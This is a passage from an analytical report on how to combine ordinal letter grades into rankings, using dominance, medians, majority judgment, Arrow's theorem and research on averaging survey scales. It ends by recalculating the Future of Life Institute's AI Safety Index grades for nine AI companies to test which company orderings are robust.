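One company dominates another, domain by domain, if its grade is at least as high in every domain and higher in at least one. None of the three companies dominates another in this way. Suppose a fourth company, Fir, got C, D, F, B and C in the same five domains. Elm equals Fir in two domains and beats it in three, so Elm dominates Fir.

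Elm then has the higher weighted average no matter which numbers replace the letter grades, as long as better grades get larger numbers and every domain has a positive weight. The proof has three steps.

1. In each domain, subtract Fir's number from Elm's. The difference is zero where the grades are equal and positive where Elm's is better. It is never negative.
2. Multiply each difference by the weight of its domain. A positive weight can't change the sign.
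3. Add the results. The sum is positive, because at least one term is positive and none is negative. Dividing it by the total weight gives Elm's lead in the weighted average.

In symbols, Σ wᵢ[vᵢ(Elm's grade) − vᵢ(Fir's grade)] > 0, where wᵢ is the weight of domain i and vᵢ assigns a number to each grade in that domain. The proof works even if these numbers differ between domains, so a B in governance need not be worth the same as a B in risk assessment.

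Without this kind of dominance, the order of two companies can depend on the weights. Oak beats Elm on risk assessment and Elm beats Oak on governance, so giving nearly all the weight to one of these domains puts its winner ahead. Development indices have the same problem. *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, by Foster, McGillivray and Seth, proposes criteria for identifying which comparisons survive a change of weights and which ones another plausible set of weights would reverse.

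### Dominance after sorting

Oak has a better grade than Elm in three of the five domains. But sorted from best to worst, Elm's grades are A, B, C, C, F and Oak's are B, B, D, F, F. Elm has sorted dominance over Oak because its grades are at least as good at every position and better at three.

If all domains have equal weight and share one set of numbers, sorted dominance also guarantees the higher average under every order-preserving rescaling. The average then depends only on which grades a company has, not on which domains they came from, so sorting the grades doesn't change it. At every position in the sorted lists, Elm's number is at least as large as Oak's, and in at least one position it is larger, so Elm has the larger total and the higher average.

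*Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule* (Balinski and Laraki, 2017) gives an equivalent test, which counts how many of a company's grades are at or above each level.

| Grades at or above | Oak | Elm | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Elm's counts are never lower than Oak's, and no weaker condition would be enough. If an F is worth 0, a company's total is its D count times the step from F to D, plus its C count times the step from D to C, and so on up to A. So a company with the higher count at even one level comes out ahead if the step up to that level is large enough.

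Statisticians and economists call this condition first-order stochastic dominance and usually apply it to probability distributions. *Invariant measures of disagreement with stochastic dominance* (2018) illustrates it with the heights of 20 men and 20 women. When both groups are sorted by height, each man is taller than the woman at the same position. *PySDTest* (2023), which describes software for testing such claims, lists three equivalent definitions, which correspond to the counts, the averages under every increasing scale, and the sorted lists. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) gives the version with a strictly higher average, which a ranking without ties needs.

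Elm's sorted list is better than Oak's, but Elm can still have the lower average if the domains are weighted unequally. If risk assessment and current harms each count for 30%, safety frameworks for 20% and the other two domains for 10% each, Elm averages 1.9 on the usual values and Oak averages 2.0.

### Whether a B means the same in every domain

Sorted dominance, unlike domain-by-domain dominance, assumes that a letter grade stands for the same level in every domain. It compares Elm's best grade, an A in existential safety, with Oak's best, a B in risk assessment. Without that assumption, someone could change the numbers assigned to grades in only some domains. For example, if a B is worth 3.8 and a C 0.5 in risk assessment and current harms, and grades keep their usual values elsewhere, Oak totals 8.6 and Elm 8.0.

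FLI's reviewers grade against a description of absolute standards, which gives the assumption some support. But "the same level" could mean at least two things. A grade of B might describe how close a company is to the best practice anyone has achieved, or how much risk it leaves. In a domain where nobody knows how to do well yet, a company could be close to the best practice and still leave a great deal of risk. A reader who compares letters across domains needs to know which meaning the graders used, and the graders may not all have used the same one.

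Marichal and Mesiar's (2009) survey, *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, shows that a lot depends on this assumption. It covers rules that combine several ordinal grades into one and whose comparisons stay the same however the grades are renumbered, provided their order is kept. Suppose a rule also treats all domains alike, never lowers the result when a grade rises, and returns the common grade when a company's grades are all the same. If the domains share a scale, the only such rules pick a fixed position in the sorted list of grades, such as the best, the median or the worst. If the rule need not treat domains alike, it can also combine maximums and minimums, as SaferAI does when it takes the better of two grades.

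If each domain has its own scale, the rule has to copy the grade from one domain and ignore the others.

### When neither kind of dominance holds

Elm has more A grades than Ash and more grades of C or above, but fewer of D or above. Neither list dominates the other, so the order of their averages depends on the numbers assigned to the letters. With the usual values, Elm leads by 2.2 to 2.0. If the letters from A to F are worth 4, 3.6, 3.2, 3 and 0, Ash leads by 3.28 to 2.80.

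*Betting on Bets* (2026) describes stochastic dominance as a partial order, meaning that it leaves some pairs unranked. Averages put every pair in order or in a tie, but only because they use the distances between grades. Ignoring those distances loses information when they are meaningful. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) compared machine learning programs on several quality measures and found that treating all the measures as ordinal gave a much less structured comparison than using the distances the measures supported.

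A scorecard could leave Elm and Ash unranked, or it could publish the condition on which their order depends. Given their grade counts, Elm has the higher average exactly when the steps from B to A and from D to C together exceed the step from F to D. As with Labs X and Y, this is true if no step is at least twice as large as another. The condition is more informative than the averages 2.2 and 2.0 because readers can see what they would have to believe to disagree with the ranking.

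### Medians and majority judgment

People who want a complete order without distances have several methods to choose from, and the three companies come out differently under each.

| Method | Result | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Median grade | Elm and Ash tie at C, Oak has D | Many ties, and the lowest grades can be ignored |
| Majority judgment | Elm, Ash, Oak | A company can lose despite better grades in most domains |
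| Pairwise majority | Oak beats Elm, Elm beats Ash, Ash beats Oak | There may be no order |
| Borda count | Elm 6, Oak 5, Ash 4 | Adding a company can reverse two others |
| Worst grade | Ash has D, Elm and Oak tie at F | All other grades are ignored |

With only five possible letters, ties between medians are common. Majority judgment, a method that Balinski and Laraki developed for elections and juries, breaks them by comparing the grades on either side of the median, then the next pair outwards, until the companies differ. The company with the better lower grade in that pair wins, and the upper grades matter only if the lower ones are equal. When one pair lies inside the other, as C and C lies between B and D, this rule favours the narrower pair, which shows more agreement. Elm and Ash both have a median of C, but the grades on either side of it are B and C for Elm and B and D for Ash,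 so Elm wins.

*A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking* (Balinski and Laraki, 2007) presented the original version of the method. With an even number of domains, this version takes the lower of the two middle grades, so it never needs the halfway point that Stevens ruled out.

Majority judgment respects sorted dominance, but it can give odd results when neither company dominates. A company with A, A, C, D and D has better grades in four of five domains than one with B, B, B, F and F, but it loses because its median is a C and the other's is a B.

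The method still needs weights. *Theory choice with ordinal grading* (Boyer-Kassem, 2026) uses it to choose between scientific theories, with criteria such as accuracy and simplicity as the judges. In one example, an imaginary astronomer of around 1600 grades Ptolemy's theory Good for accuracy, Good for consistency and Fair for simplicity, and Copernicus's theory Good, Bad and Very Good. Ptolemy's theory wins if the criteria count equally, but Copernicus's wins if simplicity counts double.

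### Pairwise majority and Borda counts

Pairwise majority compares two companies at a time and favours the one with the better grade in more domains. Oak beats Elm by three domains to two, Elm beats Ash by four to one, and Ash beats Oak by three to two. These results form a cycle, so no ranking agrees with all three. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century, with voters in place of domains.

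Cycles also occur in real data about AI. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark that tested 23 language models on 57 subjects and recorded accuracy and measures of efficiency. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. They searched through sets of three measures and found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. This shows that cycles are easy to find by searching, but it doesn't show that a typical choice of measures produces one.

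Pairwise majority can also contradict sorted dominance, as when it places Oak above Elm. Balinski and Laraki call this the domination paradox. In a 2012 poll in which 737 French voters graded the presidential candidates, François Hollande's grades dominated Nicolas Sarkozy's. Balinski and Laraki show that the same grades could have come from an electorate in which about 60% of voters graded Sarkozy slightly higher and 26% graded Hollande much higher.

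The paradox counts against pairwise majority only if grades are comparable across domains. A reader who doubts that a B means the same in two domains has no reason to think Elm's sorted list is better than Oak's. For that reader, pairwise majority has the advantage of using only the order of the companies within each domain.

The Borda count uses the same information but always gives an order, apart from ties. In each domain, a company gets one point for every company it beats. Elm gets 6 points, Oak 5 and Ash 4. Without Ash, Oak would beat Elm by 3 to 2, even though neither company's grades would change. The Borda count also ranks Oak above Ash, although Ash's sorted list is better than Oak's at three positions and equal at the other two.

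The reversal happens because the Borda count uses the number of companies between two others as a measure of the distance between them. In governance, Elm beats Oak by two points rather than one only because Ash's grade falls between theirs. Gordienko and colleagues found the same effect in world history, where adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already in the comparison, moved Claude 3 Opus from above GPT-3.5 to below it. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects. A safety scorecard that used the Borda count could have them too, since the companies it covers may change between editions. If companies are instead ranked by their average grades against absolute standards, adding or removing one doesn't change the order of the others.

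### The worst grade and the pass mark

Scoring each company by its worst grade puts Ash first, with a D. Elm and Oak both have an F. To break the tie, one can compare the second-worst grades, then the third-worst, and so on. Elm's second-worst grade is a C and Oak's is an F, so the full order is Ash, Elm, Oak. This extended rule respects sorted dominance, but the simple version leaves Elm and Oak tied.

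The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes another option, a head count, which economists use to measure poverty by counting the people below a certain line. For a scorecard, this would mean choosing a minimum grade and counting the domains in which a company falls below it. The grades then have to be comparable across domains only at that minimum. But the ranking may depend on the minimum chosen. If it is a C, Elm falls short in one domain and Ash in two, but if it is a D, Elm still falls short in one and Ash in none.

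### Arrow's theorem

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the drawbacks of pairwise majority and the Borda count aren't just accidents of those two methods. With domains in the role of voters, suppose that a rule receives only the order of the companies within each domain. Arrow's theorem says that if there are at least three companies and at least two domains, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

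- It works for every possible combination of orders.
- It always gives a consistent ranking, without cycles.
- If every domain puts one company above another, so does the final ranking.
- The order of two companies depends only on how the domains order those two.
- No single domain always decides.

Pairwise majority violates the second condition, and the Borda count violates the fourth. Copying one domain's order, the kind of rule that remained in Marichal and Mesiar's analysis of separate scales, violates the fifth.

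Arrow's theorem does not rule out medians, worst grades or averages, because they use more than the order of developers within each domain. If each letter means the same in every domain, we can also tell that Elm's A in existential safety is higher than Oak's B in risk assessment. Balinski and Laraki show that infinitely many rules then meet conditions like Arrow's. Averaging is one of them, whatever fixed values the letters are given, so the theorem is no reason to prefer medians to averages.

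Another option is to drop the first condition. Gordienko and colleagues point out that real measures don't produce every possible combination of orders. For example, there are no cycles if the models can be lined up so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. This held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they checked.

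Arrow's theorem also matters when a panel combines its reviewers' grades. If one reviewer's B is another's C, the panel has no common scale, and the letters show little more than how each reviewer ranks the developers. Morreau argues in *Grading in Groups* that combined grades can sometimes be relied on to reflect the graders' opinion when everyone is known to have the same thresholds. Otherwise they often can't, and under certain conditions the theorem applies.

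If the reviewers do share a scale, the median is harder to manipulate than the average. A reviewer who thinks a company deserves a D can lower its average by giving it an F, but this doesn't change the median if it is already above a D. Balinski and Laraki prove that, among rules that meet a few basic conditions, only those that pick the grade at a fixed position in the sorted list prevent this kind of exaggeration.

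But with medians, the order of the steps can change the result. Boyer-Kassem gives an example in which three scientists grade two theories on three criteria, using only Good and Fair. Taking each scientist's median first and then the median across scientists makes the first theory Good and the second Fair. Taking the median for each criterion first reverses the result. Each theory has four Goods and five Fairs in total, so averages with equal weights would tie in either order (calculated here). Anyone who uses medians at both steps of a scorecard therefore has to justify which step comes first. Boyer-Kassem would usually start with each person's overall judgment, because people may understand the criteria differently.

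### Whether strength in one domain can offset failure in another

The disagreement over Elm and Ash is partly about whether a high grade in one area should make up for a failing grade in another. Elm has an A in existential safety and an F for its safety framework, while Ash has nothing below a D. An average lets Elm's A offset its F by an amount that depends on the values assigned to the letters. The worst-grade rule ranks Elm below Ash because of the F, regardless of Elm's other grades.

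The best argument against offsetting is that many safety measures work only together. Tests that reveal a dangerous ability don't reduce the risk much if the company has no rule about what to do next, and the rule isn't much use without the tests. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung's example of a well-run policy that keeps nobody safe is another case of this.

The objection that averages hide failures applies at least as strongly to medians. A company with three Bs and two Fs has a median grade of B, even with no A to offset the Fs.

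However, some safety measures can make up for others. Good outside testing can compensate for weak internal testing, but ranking companies only by their worst grade ignores this if the two are in different domains. A company also gets no credit for improving anything except its weakest area, and its other grades can fall to that level without penalty. A single mistaken grade can decide the result. FLI's summer 2026 index also included 18 Fs, so at least three of the nine companies have an F and would tie for last place.

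The worst-grade rule resembles John Rawls's principle of judging social arrangements by how the worst-off people fare. That principle is appealing partly because a gain for one person doesn't compensate another for a loss. That reason doesn't apply to the domains of a scorecard, which aren't people with claims of their own, so the case for the worst-grade rule has to come from how safety measures work together.

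A scorecard's reviewers could also give each developer an overall grade. At a French wine competition in 2006, judges gave points for 14 attributes of each wine, and the total determined the medal. Balinski and Laraki report a complaint that such totals favoured correct wines over exceptional ones. They also report strong evidence that judges decided on the overall grade first and then chose points to match. When giving an overall grade, a reviewer can consider how the domains interact, but readers can't see how the reviewer did so.

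A safety scorecard could let grades offset each other only above a minimum grade, so that a company with an F in certain domains couldn't rank above others. Boyer-Kassem suggests a similar exception for funders, who could override majority judgment for certain patterns of grades and treat the top two theories as equals when each has strengths that the other's can't replace. The choice of domains would matter, because an F for a safety framework may mean that nothing obliges the company to stop when a test goes badly, whereas an F for information sharing may mean only that outsiders can't tell whether anything does. An equal-weight average lets an A elsewhere offset either F to the same extent.

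## What averaging ordinal data has done in other fields

Rescaling the grades reversed the ranking of Labs X and Y, but such examples are easy to invent, and real data might rarely behave that way. Researchers have been able to check this because psychologists, economists and universities have averaged ordinal data for decades.

The ordinal data that psychologists average mostly come from Likert items, which ask people to pick one of several ordered answers, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) surveyed articles that mentioned "Likert" in three psychology journals. Every article that analysed ordinal data treated the answers as equally spaced numbers. *Ordinal Models*, a teaching page by the psychologist Matti Vuorre, gives the number of articles as 68.

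### False alarms, misses and inversions

Liddell and Kruschke used an ordered-probit model to show what can go wrong when ordinal data are averaged. The model assumes that every answer starts as a position on an unobserved continuous scale. The positions within a group follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and fixed thresholds divide the scale into the answer categories. Researchers who simulate data from this model know each group's underlying mean and can compare it with the average of the group's answers.

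Comparing two groups by their average ordinal ratings can fail in three ways. In a false alarm, the underlying means are equal but the averages differ. In a miss, the underlying means differ but the averages don't. In an inversion, the group with the higher underlying mean has the lower average. Liddell and Kruschke found all three and published a graph showing when each happens.

The same errors appear with letter grades. In the table below, F to A are worth 0 to 4 and the thresholds lie at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, so the grades are evenly spaced. All figures were calculated for this report.

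| Group | Underlying mean | Underlying standard deviation | Average grade | Error when compared with the wide group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.50 | 2.0 | 1.03 | |
| Narrow, low | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.52 | False alarm |
| Narrow, middle | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.81 | Inversion |
| Narrow, high | 1.03 | 0.5 | 1.03 | Miss |

With these values, a group's average is the sum of the shares that get at least a D, at least a C, at least a B, and an A. These shares are about 50, 31, 16 and 7% in the wide group and 50, 2, 0 and 0% in the low narrow group. Half of each group falls below the threshold for a D and gets an F, worth 0. The wide group's average is higher because its best members get Cs, Bs and As, while its worst members, who are much worse than anyone in the narrow group, get the same 0 as everyone else with an F.

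This distortion occurs only when the groups have unequal spreads and the grades pile up at one end. If both groups were centred on a C, each would average 2.0 whatever its spread, because the losses at the top would cancel the gains at the bottom. The three narrow groups, which have equal spreads, are in the right order relative to one another.

Collecting more data makes this false alarm more likely. With 100 members in each group, a t-test would report a significant difference between the wide group and the low narrow group more than nine times in ten (calculated here), although their underlying means are equal. Liddell and Kruschke also found that averaging several ordinal items doesn't solve the problem. If every item has the same floor, averaging more of them only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value.

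These simulations can't show how often such errors happen in practice, because the rate depends on the means and spreads the researcher chooses. In one real case, Vuorre compared viewers' ratings of two films and found that a t-test and an ordered-probit model ranked them in opposite orders, but he admits he cherry-picked the pair.

Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), in *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology*, summarise Liddell and Kruschke's explanation as three causes. The most important is that the steps between answers may be unequal. The answers may also be far from normally distributed, and their spread may differ between groups. The groups in the table had perfectly even steps, so a scorecard with well-spaced grades could still have the problem.

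### Why other studies find averaging harmless

The best-known defence of averaging is *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the "laws" of statistics* (Norman, 2010). Norman replied to journal reviewers who reject t-tests and similar methods because samples are small, data aren't normal or answers are ordinal. He cited studies going back to the 1930s in which these methods worked well even when their assumptions weren't met. *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales*, a guide for medical educators, calls his evidence compelling and reports his conclusion that these tests are generally more robust than tests based on ranks. It also mentions experts who accept them only if each group has at least 5 to 10 observations and the data are roughly normal.

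Simulations of Likert items give similar results. In 2010, De Winter and Dodou drew pairs of samples from 14 distributions of answers to a five-point item. When both samples came from the same distribution, the t-test and the rank-based Mann-Whitney test each produced false positives no more than about 8% of the time, against an intended 5%. *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) describes a 1998 comparison by Nanna and Sawilowsky in which the rank test did better on both false positives and missed effects.

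These results don't contradict Liddell and Kruschke's, because the two studies define "no difference" differently. De Winter and Dodou meant that both groups gave the same distribution of answers, which rules out unequal spread, while Liddell and Kruschke meant that the groups had the same underlying mean. If a t-test finds a difference between groups that differ only in underlying spread, their grades do differ, but it would be wrong to conclude that one group's members are better on average.

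Switching to ranks doesn't remove that error either. Schnuerch and colleagues describe an invented survey in which 100 Marines and 100 college students say how often they feel sad.

| | Never | Rarely | Sometimes | Often | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marines | 40 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Students | 5 | 12 | 19 | 44 | 20 |

When the answers are numbered 1 to 5, students average 3.62 and Marines 2.75. Both kinds of test would find students sadder, but more Marines than students are always sad. Neither group has sorted dominance, so Schnuerch and colleagues would not reduce the comparison to a single number.

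That advice may be too cautious here. If the first three steps are equal, Marines would have the higher average only if the step from "often" to "always" were at least 9.7 times as large as each of them (calculated here). That is a strong assumption, though someone could hold it.

Unequal spread is also often the cause when rescaling reverses the order of two groups' averages. *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again* discusses a published example in which the two groups' scores had standard deviations of 2.08 and 0. It notes that the original order would be more likely to hold after rescaling if the spreads were more similar.

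### The dispute over happiness scales

Many economists average answers to questions about happiness and life satisfaction, so they have argued for years about the size of rescalings. Schröder and Yitzhaki objected in *Revisiting the evidence for cardinal treatment of ordinal variables* (2017) that such answers have no unit, so every order-preserving rescaling is permissible. They worked out when a rescaling can reverse the sign of a result and found published results where it does.

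Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, went further. They asked when the answers alone are enough to rank two groups by average happiness, given that people who tick the same box may still differ in happiness. With three possible answers, group A is certain to be happier than group B only under these conditions:

- Nobody in A gives the lowest answer.
- Nobody in B gives the highest answer.
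- The share of A giving the highest answer is at least as large as the share of B giving the middle one.

This is stricter than sorted dominance, which treats everyone with the same grade as equal. In an empirical companion paper, Bond and Lang (2018) re-examined nine well-known findings and found that none met the standard. For example, no two countries in the World Values Survey of 2010 to 2014 could be ranked, because every country had people in all four happiness categories except Malaysia, where none of the 1,300 respondents said they were "not at all happy".

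The ordered-probit model, which Liddell and Kruschke recommend, doesn't solve this. Bond and Lang show that its ranking of two groups is safe from rescaling only if their spreads are exactly equal. Otherwise, a rescaling that turns the normal distributions into lognormal ones, which have a long tail on one side, reverses the order. Suppose the groups have underlying means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. If each position x becomes exp(cx), a group's mean becomes exp(cμ + c²σ²/2), so a larger spread now raises the mean. The two groups tie at

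c = 2(μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₂² − σ₁²).

A negative c means that the long tail has to be on the low side.

For the wide group and the middle narrow group in the earlier table, c is only 0.16 (calculated here). At that value, the wide group's mean lies at about its 56th percentile. Bond and Lang use United States income for comparison, where the mean lies at the 74th percentile. A mild skew is therefore enough to rank the wide group higher again, as the plain average did. The average "inverted" these groups only if the normal version of the scale is the right one, and we can't tell from the grades whether it is.

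Bond and Lang's country rankings show how much a country's rank can depend on the assumed distribution of happiness. Nigeria ranked first of 59 countries when they assumed a long upper tail, as skewed as American wealth, and last when they assumed an equally long lower tail. With much milder skews in each direction, Nigeria ranked 2nd and 18th, while Mexico ranked first both times.

The relative sizes of effects also depended on the assumed distribution of happiness. With normal distributions, a one-point rise in unemployment lowered national happiness 1.73 times as much as a one-point rise in inflation. With a modest skew towards the top, the two effects were equal, and with a modest skew towards the bottom, the ratio rose to 2.06.

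### Replies about which rescalings are plausible

Most replies accept the mathematics but question whether the rescalings are plausible. Like Larroulet Philippi, *A Happy Probability* (2024) treats equal spacing as a matter of degree. It also gives a reason to expect nearly equal steps, which is that others will read the answers that way, so people who want to convey their feelings accurately do best to treat the steps as equal. It therefore holds that uncertainty about how people use a scale is no reason to abandon the assumption of equal spacing. *How Much Does the Cardinal Treatment of Ordinal Variables Matter?* (2021) takes a more practical approach and tests results against a range of plausible rescalings.

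The largest test so far is Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, which they revised in June 2026. They measure how far a rescaling departs from equal steps by

C = SD(gaps) / largest possible SD(gaps),

where the gaps are the distances between neighbouring values and SD is their standard deviation. C is 0 when all the steps are equal. It is 1 when one step takes up the whole scale and the other answers have merged. By this measure, reversing the averages of the Marines and students takes a C of at least 0.66 (calculated here).

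To find out what values of C are realistic, Kaiser and Lepinteur surveyed people in the UK in four ways. They told half of a sample to treat a satisfaction scale as having equal steps and compared their answers with the other half's. They asked people to rate how tall they were from 0 to 10 and later asked for their height in feet and inches, and they did the same for weight. They also had people set sliders to show how far apart the points on the satisfaction scale seemed. The values of C ranged from 0.105 to 0.151. Which steps were larger depended on the method, but the unevenness was only mild in all four, and Kaiser and Lepinteur use 0.20 as a rough upper limit in the revised paper.

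Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced more than 28,000 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. About 60% of the estimates change sign under at least one order-preserving rescaling, but only about 25% do under at least one plausible rescaling. Among the estimates that were statistically significant at the 5% level, plausible rescalings reversed almost none.

Effect sizes were much less stable than their signs. In an example with 1.2 million American survey responses, Kaiser and Lepinteur calculated how much extra income would make up for being unemployed. With equal steps, the amount was about $226,000 a year. Rescalings with C up to 0.20 gave amounts from $186,000 to $312,000.

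This is strong evidence that Bond and Lang's most dramatic reversals don't reflect how people use happiness scales. It doesn't address their point that a rescaling can express a value judgment. Stretching the bottom of the scale gives more weight to the least happy people, and someone may want to do that even if everyone uses the scale with equal steps. Likewise, two readers of a safety scorecard could agree on what a D and an F describe and still disagree about how much worse the F is.

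### The grade point average

The US grade point average, the source of FLI's letter values, has a problem that happiness surveys don't. Students choose different courses, and some courses are graded more strictly than others. Suppose Ann and Ben both take history, where Ann gets an A- and Ben a B+. Ann also gets Bs in two physics courses where the average grade is a C+. Ben gets an A- in two other courses where the average grade is an A-. Ben's grade point average is 3.57 and Ann's is 3.23 (calculated here), although Ann did better in the course they shared and beat the average in her other two.

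The statistician Valen Johnson argued in *Statistical Science* in 1997 that simple averaging of grades systematically puts students in strictly graded courses at a disadvantage and rewards those who pick lenient ones. He proposed that his university, Duke, rank students with an index that treats grades as ordered categories and sets separate thresholds for each course. Under this index, an A counts for little in a course where nearly everyone gets one. Duke's faculty council voted the proposal down.

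Johnson's index uses the grades of students who take courses in common to infer which courses are stricter. The averages in the AI Safety Index need less correction of this kind, because all nine companies are graded on the same six domains. If governance is graded harshly, it is graded harshly for every company, and adding the same amount to each company's governance score wouldn't change the ranking.

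Strict grading can still reduce a domain's influence on the ranking, even when domains have the same nominal weight of one sixth. Two companies can differ by at most 1 point in a domain whose grades run from F to D, but by up to 3 points in one whose grades run from F to B.

### What carries over to safety grades

Norman's evidence is about statistical tests, which FLI doesn't use to rank companies, so it is hardly relevant to the AI Safety Index. The findings on spread and floors are more relevant, with each company treated as a group and its domains as the members.

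The index's many Fs are the kind of pile-up that caused the errors in the simulated groups. A company with one respectable domain and five in which it does almost nothing can average more than a company that just misses a D- in every domain, because the average treats all Fs as equal. Whether the first company should score higher is debatable. The distortion is likely to be smallest among companies with few Fs and similar spreads of grades across domains.

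Bond and Lang tested whether different groups report happiness in the same way and rejected the idea in every case they could test. FLI's index has an advantage over happiness surveys here because the companies don't grade themselves, so none of them can get a higher grade by having a more lenient standard for a B.

The evidence about plausible rescalings applies less well to AI safety grades. FLI's own scale has a C of about 0.09 relative to equal steps between its 13 letter grades, mainly because of the wide gap between D- and F (calculated here). Replacing it with equal steps would be a mild change by Kaiser and Lepinteur's standard. But that standard comes from how the public rates its satisfaction, height and weight, and nobody has tested how AI safety reviewers space their grades. Researchers can also check satisfaction scores against later behaviour. Kaiser and Lepinteur cite work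 showing that the chance of someone leaving a job, a home or a partner falls roughly linearly as satisfaction rises. Safety grades have no comparable record of outcomes yet.

Even so, the wellbeing results suggest that Anthropic's lead over Mistral on the index deserves more trust than the claim that Anthropic leads OpenAI by more than OpenAI leads Google DeepMind. A large difference usually keeps its direction under plausible rescalings, but comparisons between the sizes of differences often don't hold.

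The order at the bottom is also fragile. Mistral's overall score of 0.33 means it scored D- or better in at most two domains. DeepSeek leads it by 0.14, which equals 0.84 points in a single domain. Raising one of Mistral's domain grades from an F to a D- would add 0.7 points on FLI's scale and close most of that gap (calculated here from the published scores).

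## Recalculating the FLI AI Safety Index

The order at the bottom of the summer 2026 index looked fragile from the overall scores alone. Testing the whole ranking requires the domain grades. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) publishes a letter grade for each of the nine companies in each of the six domains. The last two columns below compare the average of each company's letter grades on FLI's scale, calculated for this report, with FLI's published overall score.

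| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Average of letters | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.55 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 1.95 | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.05 | 1.32 |
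| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.12 | 0.33 |

Anthropic's letter grades, for example, are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55. All nine averages are lower than the published scores, by between 0.06 and 0.31, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud swap places in the ranking. Rounding can explain both discrepancies, but the letters are worth testing on their own first because they are what most readers see.

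### What the letters settle

The nine companies form 36 pairs. In 31 of them, one company dominates the other domain by domain, so no order-preserving rescaling or choice of positive weights can reverse the order of their averages. Anthropic dominates OpenAI, OpenAI dominates Google DeepMind, and all three dominate the other six. Every other company dominates Mistral, though DeepSeek's only advantage is a D- for current harms, where Mistral has an F.

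The five pairs without this kind of dominance are Meta and Z.ai, Meta and Alibaba Cloud, xAI and Z.ai, xAI and Alibaba Cloud, and xAI and DeepSeek. In each pair, Meta or xAI has a lower grade than the other company in current harms (D- for Meta, F for xAI) but a higher grade in some other domain.

Sorting each company's grades from best to worst settles these pairs too.

| Company | Grades from best to worst |
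|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+, B, B-, B-, C+, D+ |
| OpenAI | B-, C+, C+, C, C, D+ |
| Google DeepMind | B-, C+, C, C, C-, D |
| Meta | C-, D+, D+, D+, D-, F |
| Alibaba Cloud | C-, D, D-, D-, F, F |
| Z.ai | C-, D, D-, F, F, F |
| xAI | D, D, D-, F, F, F |
| DeepSeek | D-, D-, F, F, F, F |
| Mistral | D-, F, F, F, F, F |

Each list is at least as good as the next one at every position and better at one or more. If all domains have equal weight and use the same values for the letters, averaging therefore gives this order whatever those values are, as long as better letters get higher numbers. FLI's school-grade values, including the wide gap between D- and F, don't affect the order, and no other choice of values would put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. The order matches FLI's published ranking except for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

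Some of the lower places depend on small differences between the lists. Alibaba Cloud's list is better than Z.ai's at only one position, and the same is true of Z.ai's list compared with xAI's and DeepSeek's compared with Mistral's. If Z.ai had received a D- instead of a C- for current harms, it would have ranked below xAI.

The letter grades also give some support to the claim that Anthropic leads OpenAI by more than OpenAI leads Google DeepMind. On FLI's values, the two gaps between the letter averages are 0.45 and 0.15. An order-preserving rescaling can reverse this only if the steps from C- to C and from D to D+ together exceed seven other steps combined. The first gap therefore stays larger under the weak assumption that no step on the scale is more than 3.5 times as large as any other. The gaps between the published scores are much closer in size, at 0.38 and 0.27, and this argument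 doesn't cover them because those scores contain differences that the letters leave out.

Dominance can also be used to compare domains. FLI calls existential safety the industry's weakest domain. Each of the nine companies received its lowest published grade, or tied for its lowest, in existential safety, so the claim holds for any numerical values that keep the letters in order. It still assumes that the graders were equally strict in all six domains.

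Mistral's last place is the most secure result based on the letter grades, but the company disputes what the grades measure. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral complained that the FLI report's approach penalises open-source work like its own. Businesses can download Mistral's models and add their own safety controls, and Mistral argues that open models are a check on the concentration of power. If the indicators do undervalue open-source work, Mistral's grades are too low, and changing the numbers assigned to each letter won't correct that.

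### What rounding hides

FLI's overall score is the average of six domain scores. The table shows these domain scores rounded to letter grades, so averaging the letters loses information. The resulting errors all make the average too low, which suggests that FLI rounds down. If so, an F covers every domain score from 0 to just under 0.7, and a C+ covers every score from 2.3 to just under 2.7.

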